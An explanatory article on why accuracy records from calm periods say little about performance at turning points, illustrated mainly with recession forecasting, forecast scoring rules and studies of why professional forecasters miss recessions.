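# Why track records from calm periods mislead about performance at turning points

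## What does a track record measure, and what is a turning point?

A track record is the set of past forecasts or decisions, with their outcomes, that people use to estimate how reliable someone or something is, such as a weather service, an economic forecaster, a bank supervisor or an AI system. Most of a track record comes from calm periods, when conditions stay close to those of the recent past. A turning point is a moment when the process being forecast or supervised changes state, as when an economy slides into recession. A forecaster who does very well in calm periods can therefore have an excellent average despite doing badly at turning points.

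### Turning points and base rates

The American business cycle is a well-documented case. A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, dates US recessions. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The peak is the last month of an expansion, and the trough is the last month of a recession. Both are turning points, so the term covers the start of a recovery as well as the start of a slump. *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* (Loungani and Trehan, 2002) uses the term in the same way.

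Turning points are much rarer than bad times. NBER's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions* lists 12 peaks and 12 troughs in the 894 months from November 1945 to April 2020. The economy was in recession for 124 of those months, about 14%, but only 24 months, or 2.7%, were peaks or troughs. Each percentage is a base rate, which is how often an event happens overall, before considering the details of a particular case. Base rates also depend on the unit of counting. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) counts by year across 63 countries and finds 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or 12%. Forecasters had foreseen five of them by April of the year before.

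A forecaster who always knew whether the economy was in recession in the current month, and predicted the same state for the next month, would have been right 97.3% of the time over those 894 months. The forecaster would have missed all 24 changes of state and made no other errors. Meteorologists call this kind of forecast "persistence" and use it as a benchmark that a skilled forecaster ought to beat.

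Even this imaginary forecaster has an unfair advantage, because nobody knows the current state that quickly. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the committee has announced turning points between four and 21 months after they happened.

### Scoring yes-or-no calls

In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of a tornado forecasting experiment. For each of 18 districts, usually twice a day from March to May, Finley stated whether conditions favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results into 2,803 forecasts, with tornadoes in 51 cases. Finley predicted 28 of the 51. The other 23 were misses, events that the forecaster did not predict. Another 72 forecasts were false alarms, predictions of an event that did not happen. In the remaining 2,680 cases Finley predicted no tornado and none came.

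The hit rate is the share of all yes-or-no calls that were right. Finley's was 96.6%. (Meteorologists often use "hit rate" to mean the share of actual events that the forecaster caught, which for Finley was 28 out of 51, or 55%.) Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a person who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

So by hit rate Finley did worse than someone who never forecast a tornado. That comparison assumes that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, because it counts every error the same. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) explains that the share of wrong calls belongs to a family of scores, each of which weights misses against false alarms in a different ratio. For the share of wrong calls, the ratio is one to one.

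Which forecaster did better depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose a miss is *c* times as bad. Finley's weighted error total is then 72 + 23*c*, and the total for someone who never forecasts a tornado is 51*c*. Finley's total is lower once *c* is above roughly 2.6. Anyone who thinks a tornado without warning is three times as bad as a needless warning should therefore prefer Finley, even though he made more errors.

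### Scoring numbers and probabilities

When a forecast is a quantity, a common measure is the squared error, which is the square of the gap between forecast and outcome. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of specialists linked to the World Meteorological Organization, illustrates it with ten temperature forecasts. The worst missed by six degrees, for a squared error of 36. The squared errors of all ten add up to 100, so that one miss accounts for more than a third of the total. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, which helps somewhat with turning points, but the result is still an average over every day in the sample.

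The Brier score applies the same idea to probabilities. Count an event as 1 and a non-event as 0, then square the gap between that and the stated probability. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, and lower is better. The score comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who worried that forecasters were studying the scoring system when they should have been studying the weather. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. The modern one is half of that.)

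A forecaster with no skill can get a good Brier score when the event is rare. If an event has a base rate of 2%, a forecaster who knows only the base rate and says 2% every time will average 0.0196, which looks excellent. The same strategy scores 0.21 for an event with a base rate of 30%. In Brier's own example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the ten real forecasts score 0.095 on the modern scale. Those forecasts show real skill, yet their score is nearly five times worse than the unskilled forecaster's score on the rare event. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Brier scores from a quiet decade and a turbulent decade are therefore not directly comparable.

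The forecaster who always says 2% is calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Similarly, if it rains on 30 of the 100 days for which a forecaster gave a 30% chance, those forecasts are calibrated. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. The forecaster who always says 2% has none, while someone who averages 60% before events and 5% before non-events discriminates well.

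Professional forecasts can come close to this. Dimitriadis and colleagues examined the average forecast from a long-running survey of US forecasters, who give the probability that output will shrink in a given quarter. Output shrank in 16% of the 195 quarters studied. The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated at every horizon, but those made four quarters ahead had virtually no discrimination. A user who checked only calibration would have found little wrong with these forecasts, even though they gave almost no indication of when output would shrink.

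A proper scoring rule is a score that forecasters optimise, on average, only by stating what they believe. One example is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%. If the score used the plain gap instead of the squared gap, the honest forecast would have an expected score of 0.42 and the exaggerated one 0.30, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

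With rare events, that flaw rewards forecasters for denying the risk. A forecaster who believes in a 2% risk expects a plain gap of about 0.039 from saying 2% and only 0.020 from saying zero. The Brier score favors the honest forecast, but only slightly, with an expected score of 0.0196 against 0.0200 for saying zero. A proper score can therefore still barely penalize a forecaster for denying a small risk. This is one reason to use scores that put more weight on the tail, the rare and extreme end of the range of outcomes, though such scores have their own difficulties.

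### The record as a weighted average

Let *p* be the share of turning points in a record, and let reliability mean the hit rate within each kind of case. Then:

overall reliability = (1 − *p*) × calm reliability + *p* × turning-point reliability

Overall accuracy is the average of accuracy at turning points and accuracy in all other cases, weighted by the number of cases in each. When turning points are rare, it is therefore a poor measure of performance at them. If they are 2% of cases, a forecaster who gets every turning point wrong scores only two percentage points lower than one who gets every turning point right, assuming they do equally well on the other cases.

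In a hypothetical comparison of two systems, 2% of the cases on record are turning points. An error in a calm case does 1 unit of harm, and an error at a turning point does 100.

| | Right in calm cases | Right at turning points | Right overall | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 99.5% | 40% | 98.3% | about 1.20 |
| System B | 98% | 90% | 97.8% | about 0.22 |

A's overall figure is 0.98 × 99.5% + 0.02 × 40% = 97.5% + 0.8% = 98.3%. B's is 0.98 × 98% + 0.02 × 90% = 96.0% + 1.8% = 97.8%. A has the better record by about half a percentage point.

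Each kind of case adds to a system's expected loss by its share of cases times the error rate times the loss from an error. For A, calm cases add 0.98 × 0.005 × 1, or about 0.005, and turning points add 0.02 × 0.60 × 100, or 1.20. For B, the two amounts are about 0.02 and 0.20. A has the better track record, but its expected loss is more than five times B's.

The size of that gap depends on the assumed factor of 100, but B still does less total harm if an error at a turning point is only about one and a half times as harmful as an error in a calm period.

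Which system looks more reliable also depends partly on how eventful the observation period happened to be. If the share of turning points rises from 2% to 3% and neither system changes, B has the better record, at 97.8% against 97.7%.

A's 98.3% is still the right estimate of how often A will be correct if the future has the same mix of cases as the past. If all errors are equally bad, A is also the better choice for that future. But the figure misleads people when they read it as a measure of how A will do in a crisis.

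### Outweighed or absent

The record in the example includes turning points, but the calm cases outweigh them. In 1,000 cases there would be about 20 turning points, of which A would get 8 right and B 18. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research warns that pooled results lean towards the most common regime, such as days without severe weather. It suggests splitting the sample into similar groups, provided that each group is large enough to give reliable results.

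Splitting the record shows which system to worry about, but nobody can use the split to run A in calm periods and switch to B at turning points. That would require recognising a turning point as it happens, and even the NBER's committee needs months to identify one.

A record with no turning points is a different and worse problem, because it contains no information about performance at them. When *p* is zero, the second term of the formula vanishes. A then scores 99.5% and B 98%, and those scores would be the same if A were the one that got 90% of turning points right. Weighting errors at turning points more heavily does not help either, because any weight, however large, multiplies zero cases.

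Records from calm periods can be long. Someone who began making monthly forecasts of American recessions in July 2009, the month after a trough, would have worked for 128 months before the next peak, in February 2020, with no recession to test the forecasts. Evidence about how well such a forecaster predicts recessions then has to come from elsewhere. Loungani and Trehan note that one country's recent history contains only a limited number of recessions, and turn to a study that pools many countries.

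A track record can also include turning points but no severe ones. The American recessions that began between 1948 and 2020 lasted between two and 18 months, while the one that began in August 1929 lasted 43 months. A record that covers only the later period includes a dozen recessions but none on the scale of the Depression.

Good judgement can look like a mistake when the event it allowed for is missing from the record. Economists call this the "peso problem". The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) explains that asset prices depend partly on unlikely outcomes. When one of those outcomes would be very different from today's conditions, prices that allow for it can make a sound market look flawed. *Peso Problems in the Estimation of the C-CAPM* studies the effect in a standard model that links asset prices to consumption. If investors expect a catastrophe that doesn't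 occur in the sample, an economist who fits the model to that sample gets implausible estimates of how much they dislike risk. System B could be misjudged in the same way. Suppose its extra errors in calm periods are false alarms that come from being alert to turning points. A record without a turning point includes those errors but not the benefit of being alert, so B looks like the worse system.

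## How often have professional forecasters seen a recession coming?

The study by An and colleagues covers 153 recessions in 29 advanced and 34 emerging economies from 1992 to 2014. Forecasters had predicted only five of these recessions by April of the year before, 84 by April of the recession year, and 118 by October of that year.

### 153 recessions at four dates

A recession in this count is a calendar year in which real GDP (an economy's output, adjusted for inflation) fell. This definition is cruder than the NBER's method. It leaves out the American recession of 2001, because output did not fall over that year as a whole. It also counts a long slump once for every year it lasted, so Greece alone accounts for six of the 153 recessions. Going by the list in the paper's appendix, 47 of the 153 directly followed another recession year in the same country. Those 47 are not strictly turning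 points, and they should be easier to forecast. An and colleagues note that a more elaborate quarterly definition, applied to fewer countries, leads to a fairly similar assessment.

An and colleagues compared forecasts from two sources with the outcome. Consensus Economics, a private firm, polls banks and other analysts and publishes their average forecast, which economists call the consensus. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes its own forecasts every April and October. An and colleagues checked the forecasts from each source at four dates, and counted a forecast as predicting a recession if it was for negative growth.

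| Date of forecast | Consensus: recessions called (of 153) | Consensus: false alarms | IMF: recessions called (of 153) | IMF: false alarms | Mean error in recession years, Consensus / IMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 5 | 8 | 6 | 14 | −5.85 / −5.85 |
| October, year before | 14 | 18 | 17 | 11 | −4.82 / −5.15 |
| April, recession year | 84 | 27 | 81 | 24 | −2.01 / −1.94 |
| October, recession year | 118 | 33 | 113 | 27 | −0.41 / −0.52 |

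The last column is actual growth minus forecast growth, in percentage points. In April of the year before a recession, forecasters typically expected growth of about 3%, and output then fell by nearly as much. The consensus missed by 4.68 points in advanced economies and 7.35 in emerging ones. By October of the recession year, the average miss was under half a point, but forecasters then had data for about half of that year. Even so, the consensus still predicted growth in 35 of the 153 cases.

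The IMF's forecasts nearly match those of private forecasters at every date, and the correlation between their errors is above 0.9, so checking one against the other gives very little extra protection.

An and colleagues also split the record at the Great Recession, the global slump of 2008 and 2009. Before it, the consensus predicted none of 70 recessions by April of the year before the recession, and one by October. From 2008 on, it predicted five of 83 by April and ten by October. The later period looks much better by April of the recession year, when the consensus had predicted 59 of the 83 recessions, compared with 25 of the 70 in the earlier period. The average error at that point fell from 2.81 points in the earlier period to 1.33 in the later one.

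The mix of cases probably explains much of that apparent improvement in forecasting. In the paper's list, 40 of the 83 later recessions happened in 2009, and by April of that year it was obvious that the world economy was in trouble. Another 19 happened between 2010 and 2014 in countries where output had already shrunk the year before.

### The forecaster who never predicts a recession

Consensus forecasts made in April of the year before were right for five of the 153 recessions and 1,145 of the 1,153 other years. That is 1,150 correct forecasts out of 1,306, a hit rate of 88.1%. A forecaster who never predicted a recession would have been right for all 1,153 other years, a hit rate of 88.3%.

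This is the same problem as with Finley's tornado forecasts. Compared with never predicting a recession, each correct recession call adds one right answer and each false alarm removes one, so a forecaster gets a higher hit rate only if more than half of their recession calls are right. The April consensus made five correct calls and eight false ones, which left it with three fewer right answers than never predicting a recession would have given. The October consensus had four fewer. The consensus did better than never predicting a recession only in the recession year itself, when its hit rate was 92.6% in April and 94.8% in October.

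A hit rate of 88% a year ahead mostly measures how often economies grow. But the professionals' recession calls were real warnings. Five of the 13 they made in April were right, which is 38%, when the base rate was 12%. So the comparison doesn't show that they knew less than a person who always says no. As with Finley, the consensus does better than always saying no once a miss counts as more than 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

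Professional forecasters predicted a recession a year ahead only 13 times in 1,306 country-years, while 153 recessions happened. At that range, their forecasts were nearly the same as those of a forecaster who never predicts a recession.

This way of scoring forecasters can be unfair, because they gave a single growth number, which can hide their worry about a recession. Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance of 3% growth and a 30% chance of a 3% fall. The average is 1.2% growth, so a forecaster who reports it honestly will predict growth despite seeing a 30% chance of a recession. Averaging across forecasters has a similar effect, since a few pessimists rarely pull the consensus below zero.

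This objection explains some of the misses, but probably not the pattern in the April forecasts. A worried forecaster would at least have predicted lower growth for the recession years. An and colleagues found that forecasts for those years started very close to the average for all years, and only began to drop below it around the middle of the year before the recession.

### The same result since the 1980s

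Researchers had reported similar failures before 2018. Victor Zarnowitz, who studied American forecasts over several decades, concluded in 1986 that they "go seriously wrong" when the economy slows or contracts. Loungani and Trehan quote him and cite a later study by Fintzen and Stekler, who looked at the three American recessions before 2001 and found that forecasters had not recognised them even as they occurred.

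In 2001, Prakash Loungani, an economist at the IMF, looked beyond the United States at consensus forecasts for 63 countries up to 1999, a period with 72 recessions. In April of the year before each recession, the consensus forecast was for growth in all but two cases, Russia and Ukraine in 1996. By April of the recession year, forecasters were predicting a recession in a little over a third of the cases, and by October in 50 of the 72.

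*How Well Are Recessions and Recoveries Forecast?* (Loungani and Tamirisa, 2009) tracked the consensus forecast for American growth in 2008, during the global financial crisis. The forecast was around 3% in January 2007 and still about 1¾% in September 2008, nine months after the NBER's later date for the start of the recession. Forecasts were worst around banking crises. In advanced economies, the average error was 3.0 percentage points for recessions in the year after a banking crisis, compared with 1.3 for recessions in general.

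Ahir and Loungani (2014), in *There Will Be Growth in the Spring*, counted 62 recessions worldwide in 2008 and 2009. Near the end of the year before each one, forecasters had still not predicted it. They became more willing to predict recessions once the scale of the crisis was clear. By September 2009 they were predicting recessions in eight countries for 2010. Three of those predictions were right and five were false alarms, although eight predictions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

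These studies are not all independent. Loungani worked on all the international ones, which use the same firm's forecasts and cover overlapping years, so they are better treated as a single record that has been extended over time. The American work by Zarnowitz and by Fintzen and Stekler is separate evidence, and it supports the same conclusion.

Forecasters predict recoveries much better than recessions. Loungani and Trehan found that, in 26 industrialised countries, the average forecast made in April of the year before a recovery was off by 0.1 points, compared with 3.5 points for recessions.

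Forecasters' success at predicting recoveries may come from a good default assumption rather than skill at spotting troughs. They tended to assume that a recession would end within a year, and most did. Britain's 1991 recession continued into 1992, but forecasters spent all of 1991 expecting 1992 to be a normal year and realised their mistake only in the middle of 1992. Someone who always predicts normal growth will be right about most recoveries without being able to foresee them, but will miss every recession.

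### What can be said for the forecasters

Forecasters do reasonably well at tasks other than predicting recessions, which make up most of their work. The Economist checked 100,000 growth forecasts for 15 rich countries in *GDP predictions are reliable only in the short term*. Forecasts made in early September for the year ending four months later missed by 0.4 percentage points on average. The average miss was 0.8 points for forecasts made a year out, and forecasts made 22 months out did far worse. In Euromoney's *A load of crystal balls*, Zarnowitz likewise called forecasts for the next few months or quarter quite good much of the time.

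Those averages are useful for a company planning next year's budget in an ordinary year. They are a weak defence of forecasters at turning points, because they pool all years and most years are ordinary. They also need to be compared with a benchmark, such as predicting 2.5% growth every year. In the Euromoney article, the economist Owen Lamont judged that the consensus did a little better than that overall.

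Forecasters usually notice trouble before a recession, but they lower their growth forecasts too slowly. In 134 of the 153 recessions in the An sample, the consensus forecast fell between April and October of the year before. Over the next six months, it fell in 147. Judging from the mean errors in the table, forecasters cut their growth forecasts by about one percentage point by that October and another 2.8 points by the following April. The forecasts typically reached zero only after the recession had begun.

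The direction of forecast revisions is less useful to readers than 134 out of 153 makes it sound. Forecasts for the average year also drifted down over the two years before the outcome, so a downgrade alone is weak evidence of a coming recession. A forecast that falls faster than usual is a better signal. An and colleagues found that forecasts for recession years diverged from the general drift about six months before the year began, which gives some warning, though not much.

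Forecasters also rarely predicted recessions that didn't happen. The April consensus had eight such false alarms in 1,153 chances. The number rose to 33 by October of the year in question, but many of those were decent forecasts that counted as false alarms only because forecasters expected growth just below zero and it came in just above.

An and colleagues suggest that missing information, poor incentives or a reluctance to accept bad news may explain why forecasters move too slowly, but they do not choose among these explanations.

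### Asking for probabilities instead

A forecaster who states a probability can express worry about a recession without predicting one outright. The *Survey of Professional Forecasters*, which the Philadelphia Fed has run since 1990, has collected such probabilities since 1968. Each quarter, forecasters estimate the chance that American output will shrink in the current quarter and in each of the next four. A single quarter of falling output doesn't always mean a recession by the NBER's definition, but the two overlap heavily.

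These are the forecasts that turned out to be fairly well calibrated but to have almost no discrimination four quarters ahead. Dimitriadis and colleagues show how the information drains away with distance by splitting the average Brier score into three parts:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty here is the score a forecaster would get by always forecasting the base rate for the period. Miscalibration worsens the score, and discrimination improves it. Output shrank in 23% of 61 quarters between 1972 and 2006, which gives an uncertainty of 0.177.

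| Quarters ahead | Average Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 0.104 |
| 2 | 0.144 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.177 | 0.018 |

One quarter ahead, the average forecast is clearly better than repeating the base rate. Four quarters ahead, it scores 0.177, the same as forecasting 23% every time. That comparison unfairly favors the base rate, since nobody could have known in 1972 that it would be 23%. The sample of 61 quarters is also small, and output fell in about 14 of them. But the discrimination result also holds in the longer sample of 195 quarters.

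Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the survey's average forecast scored better than the forecasts of one of its most regular participants. That participant's score at two quarters ahead, 0.207, was already worse than the base rate's.

So the survey's useful warnings have come about a quarter ahead or when output was already falling. Its growth forecasts have also been late. FXStreet's *US: The sobering record of real GDP forecasts during recessions* (2022) covers the survey's history since 1968 and finds much larger errors in recessions than at other times. The forecasts were mostly too optimistic, even for the next quarter. It is hard to blame forecasters for some of this delay, since the NBER's committee needs at least four months to date a turning point that has already happened.

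Recent surveys provide examples of forecasts that contain little information. The table gives the average probability of a fall in output, in percent, from the Philadelphia Fed's surveys for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and from its *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), which also reprints figures from the second quarter.

| Survey | Current quarter | 1 ahead | 2 ahead | 3 ahead | 4 ahead |
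|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, fourth quarter | 22.9 | 24.0 | 26.3 | 24.8 | 23.6 |
| 2026, first quarter | 17.8 | 20.9 | 21.9 | 22.7 | 23.6 |
| 2026, second quarter | – | 25.1 | 24.5 | 25.7 | 23.0 |
| 2026, third quarter | 13.3 | 20.0 | 21.5 | 22.0 | 20.8 |

The figure for the current quarter falls from 22.9% to 13.3%, while the figure for four quarters ahead stays between 20.8% and 23.6%. That steadiness is honest forecasting, because forecasters who know very little about a quarter that far off should give roughly the same answer each time, near the base rate. A steady 23% is therefore no reason for a reader to feel reassured or alarmed.

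### The record since 2014

The An sample stops in 2014, but a count by Andrew Brigden, chief economist at the London firm Fathom Consulting, covers later years (BNN Bloomberg, 2019). Brigden found 469 downturns around the world since 1988. The IMF had predicted four of them (under 1%) by the spring of the year before the downturn, and 111 (24%) by the spring of the downturn year. It did better in the An sample, predicting 4% and 53% at the same dates. Brigden's count has three times as many downturns, so it presumably includes many more small economies, which get less attention from forecasters and have poorer data.

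In October 2019 the IMF forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.4% in 2020. By April 2020 it was forecasting a fall of 3%, which turned out to be close. The October forecast was badly wrong, but it is weak evidence about anyone's skill at forecasting ordinary recessions, because no economic model could have included the pandemic. Zarnowitz made the same argument about the recession of 1990–91, saying that people shouldn't blame forecasters for failing to predict shocks like the war with Iraq. That seems a fair judgement of the forecasters, but it doesn't reduce the losses of people who relied on them.

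One forecaster, Brigden, said about two years beforehand that an American recession was due in 2020. This is a hit on a yes-or-no count, with an unusually long lead. It's hard to give it much credit, though, because the recession resulted from a virus that nobody had heard of when Brigden made the forecast. It's impossible to say whether the economy would have turned down in 2020 anyway.

Economists made the opposite mistake in the years after the pandemic. While the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates, their average estimate of the odds of a recession reached 65%, according to My Valley Jobs Today's *From AI bubble fears to the job market's 'Great Freeze'*, but no recession came.

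### What forecasters expected at the end of 2026

In late 2026, forecasters again expected growth to continue. Respondents to the third-quarter Philadelphia Fed survey predicted growth of 2.1% to 2.4% in each year from 2026 to 2029. *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (Chinn, 2026) summarizes the next survey as continued growth with a low probability of a fall in output. At the end of November, the Financial Times and the University of Chicago's Booth School asked macroeconomists when the next American recession would start, and the most common answer was 2029 or later (Econbrowser, *FT-Booth Survey*, 2026). The large banks were slightly more cautious, expecting growth to slow from 2.6% in 2026 to between 1.9% and 2.5% in 2027, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, 2026), citing Bloomberg.

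But the consultancy Oxford Economics warned that risks were growing despite the strong figures and that the economy looked to be late in its cycle, as Pringle (2026) reports in *The seeds of the next recession are being sown*.

The past record gives some reason to trust the forecast of low risk for the next quarter or so, because the Philadelphia Fed's forecasters have been able to tell good quarters from bad that far ahead. The answer "2029 or later" deserves very little trust, because forecasters would probably be giving much the same answer if a recession were going to start in late 2027. The Oxford Economics warning that risks are building is difficult to score because it has no date or probability attached, so a recession at any time could be counted as proving it right.

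The economists in the Booth survey were more specific about the likely cause, which they expected to be a collapse in AI spending. Bank of America's economists argued that such a collapse would drag down share prices, consumption and jobs, and raise the risk of a recession. These claims about what would happen if the spending stopped could be correct even if nobody can say when it will stop, and a reader who distrusts predicted recession dates can still watch the spending.

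## Why do forecasters miss recessions?

There are four main explanations for why forecasters so rarely predict recessions. The single growth number they publish may leave out their worries, they may react too slowly to news, they may have more to lose from a false alarm than from a miss, or their models may pull every forecast back towards normal growth. It matters which is right because asking for probabilities would help only if forecasters already see a risk that their published number doesn't show.

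### The best single number is rarely a recession

Suppose a forecaster sees an 85% chance that the economy will grow by 3% next year and a 15% chance that it will shrink by 2%. The expected value, or probability-weighted average, is 0.85 × 3 − 0.15 × 2 = 2.25% growth. A forecaster who wants the smallest average squared error should report that number. If the probabilities are well calibrated, a recession will follow 15% of such forecasts, and the forecaster will miss every one because the reported number was always growth of 2.25%.

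With these two outcomes, the expected value falls below zero only when the chance of a recession is above 60%, and forecasters rarely have good reason to be that confident a year ahead.

Large errors in recession years are also weaker evidence of excessive optimism than they seem. In the example, the forecast is 4.25 points too high when a recession comes and 0.75 points too low when it doesn't, and these errors cancel out on average. The forecaster will still look far too optimistic to anyone who afterwards examines only the recession years.

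Real forecasts were not quite this good. Forecasts that are true expected values shouldn't drift in a predictable direction, but An and colleagues found that forecasts for the average year drifted down, so forecasters probably started out too optimistic. The downward drift could also have been bad luck, since the sample includes the 2009 recession.

A single growth forecast can leave out a warning that a stated probability would include. In the long-running American survey, the probabilities forecasters gave four quarters ahead barely distinguished downturns from other periods, so the growth forecasts left out very little warning at that range. The probabilities given one quarter ahead were useful, so a single growth number does omit information there.

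### Slow updating

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested forecasters without picking out years by how they ended. Forecasters who have used all the available news should have no idea which way their next revision will go, because anyone who expects to cut a forecast next month should cut it now. The test takes successive forecasts of the same event and estimates *b* in this equation:

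next revision = *a* + *b* × previous revision

If forecasters use news at once, successive revisions to their forecasts are uncorrelated, but if one cut tends to be followed by another, the correlation is positive. Nordhaus ran 51 such tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50. His explanation was that "we break the good or bad news to ourselves slowly".

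An and colleagues ran the test on their 63 countries, checking whether the revision between October and the following April predicted the next one, between April and October of the year being forecast. The table gives *b* for each kind of year. The p-value is the chance of an estimate at least that far from zero if the true value were zero, so a high p-value means the data are consistent with zero.

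| Forecasts | Ordinary years | Recession years | p-value, recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, all countries | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Consensus, advanced | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Consensus, emerging | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| IMF, all countries | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.82 |

In ordinary years, a one-point cut in the consensus forecast by April was typically followed by a further cut of about a third of a point by October. In recession years the further cut was less than a tenth of a point, and An and colleagues conclude that forecasters' slowness to revise disappears in recessions.

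That conclusion seems too strong. The estimate of 0.09 is imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.3. The equation also gives recession years their own constant, which implies that forecasters cut their forecasts by about 1.4 points between April and October even where they had made no cut before. Those cuts could reflect fresh bad news or a slowness common to all recessions, and the test can't separate the two. The test also starts too late to cover the spring and summer of the year before, when forecasters still expected nearly normal growth.

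Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, measure slowness by comparing each revision with the error that remains after it. In the simplest version of their model, a share λ of forecasters learn nothing new in a given quarter and keep their old forecasts, while the rest update fully. They call λ the degree of information rigidity. The average forecast then moves only part of the way to where the news should take it, which leaves, on average:

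remaining error = λ / (1 − λ) × revision

If the news justifies a two-point cut and λ is 0.5, the average forecast falls by one point and is still one point too high. For American inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimate the multiplier at 1.23. That makes λ about 0.55, as if each forecaster took in new information every six to seven months. The estimated interval is about four months for five American variables, including output, and four to five months for forecasts covering 12 countries.

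The consensus changes every month, so forecasters don't ignore the news for months. Coibion and Gorodnichenko think it more likely that forecasters watch the data constantly but give each new figure limited weight because the data is noisy. This explanation leads to the same equation and makes the slowness sensible. But Jeff Fuhrer found that individuals in American and European surveys also underreact to news and seem anchored to the long-run average. That is harder to excuse, because people who weighed noisy evidence correctly wouldn't make revisions that an outsider could predict. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) finds that expectations of output react too little to an oil shock, in a pattern that existing theories struggle to explain, so the cause is still unsettled.

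Calm periods seem to make forecasters slower to update their forecasts. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that rigidity fell during the volatile 1970s, reached its lowest point in 1983–84, and then rose through the calmer decades to a peak in 2009. In their simple model, forecasters went from updating about once a quarter to about once every two and a half quarters. When conditions are stable, updating less often does little harm to accuracy. A long calm stretch can therefore improve a forecaster's track record while making the forecaster slower to notice that the calm has ended.

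The same study found that rigidity stays high as a recession begins and falls only after three or four quarters, which is about how long the NBER takes to announce one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, forecasters revised quickly. They seem to respond much better to a shock that everyone can see than to a gradual downturn.

Even so, slow updating probably explains only a minority of the error a year ahead. Between April and October of the year before a recession, forecasters cut the consensus by about one point, but it was still 4.8 points too high. With a multiplier of 1.23, that cut implies about 1.3 points of further cuts, or roughly a quarter of the remaining error. This calculation is rough because it applies an estimate from quarterly inflation forecasts to half-yearly growth forecasts, but forecasters would have to update several times more slowly than it assumes for slow updating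 to explain the whole error.

### Careers and publicity

A forecaster who is alone in predicting a recession that never comes looks worse than one who misses a recession along with everyone else. This could lead forecasters to herd, which means staying close to the consensus even when they privately expect something worse.

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, argue that wanting publicity pushes forecasters the other way. In their model, employers reward accuracy and also pay a bonus for the publicity a correct forecast brings, which is split among everyone who got it right. Forecasters would all report the expected value if they were paid only for accuracy, but would spread out in proportion to the probabilities if they were paid only for publicity. In the earlier example, publicity alone would lead 15% of them to predict a recession, because only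 those few would share the bonus if one came. The average forecast would still be 2.25% growth.

Researchers tested whether forecasters who gain more from publicity stray further from the consensus, using 1,197 forecasts of American growth from the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators, made between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity, were on average 0.82 percentage points away from the consensus. Economists at industrial companies, who forecast mainly for internal planning, were 0.37 percentage points away. The type of employer explained about 10% of the variation in distance from the consensus.

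Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that forecasters make more radical and less accurate predictions as they become established. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, they moved another 0.22 points from the consensus with every ten years of experience. Those who stayed with one employer changed little, and the movement was concentrated among 11 people who founded firms bearing their own names. This pattern fits theEXPLANATION that forecasters make radical predictions for publicity better than the explanation that younger forecasters stay near the consensus to protect their careers.

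*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) contradicts Lamont's result and suggests that different survey methods may explain both findings. One difference is that Lamont's data came from Business Week, which printed forecasters' names, while the Philadelphia Fed's survey keeps individual answers anonymous.

These studies are good evidence that incentives affect individual forecasts. Whether incentives affect the consensus is much less clear, because publicity seekers' forecasts above and below it largely cancel out. Incentives could explain the missed recessions only if they pushed most forecasters in the same direction.

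Coibion and Gorodnichenko point out that forecasters who dislike revising their forecasts would produce the same link between revisions and errors as forecasters who learn slowly. To check for this, they also examined ordinary consumers, who answer anonymously, and the inflation expectations implied by market prices, where investors have money at stake. Both sets of expectations also adjusted slowly, as the professionals' did, although the market estimate was imprecise.

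They also found that academics were less sluggish than commercial banks, and treat this as evidence against the reputation explanation because academics forecast for an outside audience. This is less convincing, because an academic with a secure job may have less to fear from being wrong. All of these tests concern inflation, so they provide little direct evidence about whether forecasters fear being alone in predicting a recession. The IMF's record also casts doubt on the reputation explanation, because the IMF doesn't compete for forecasting clients, yet its errors were nearly the same as those of private forecasters. But its officials may have their own reasons not to alarm a member government.

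### Models that expect a return to normal

Many economic models assume that growth returns to a steady rate after a disturbance. Forecasters who rely on these models should have trouble predicting any large departure from normal growth, including a boom.

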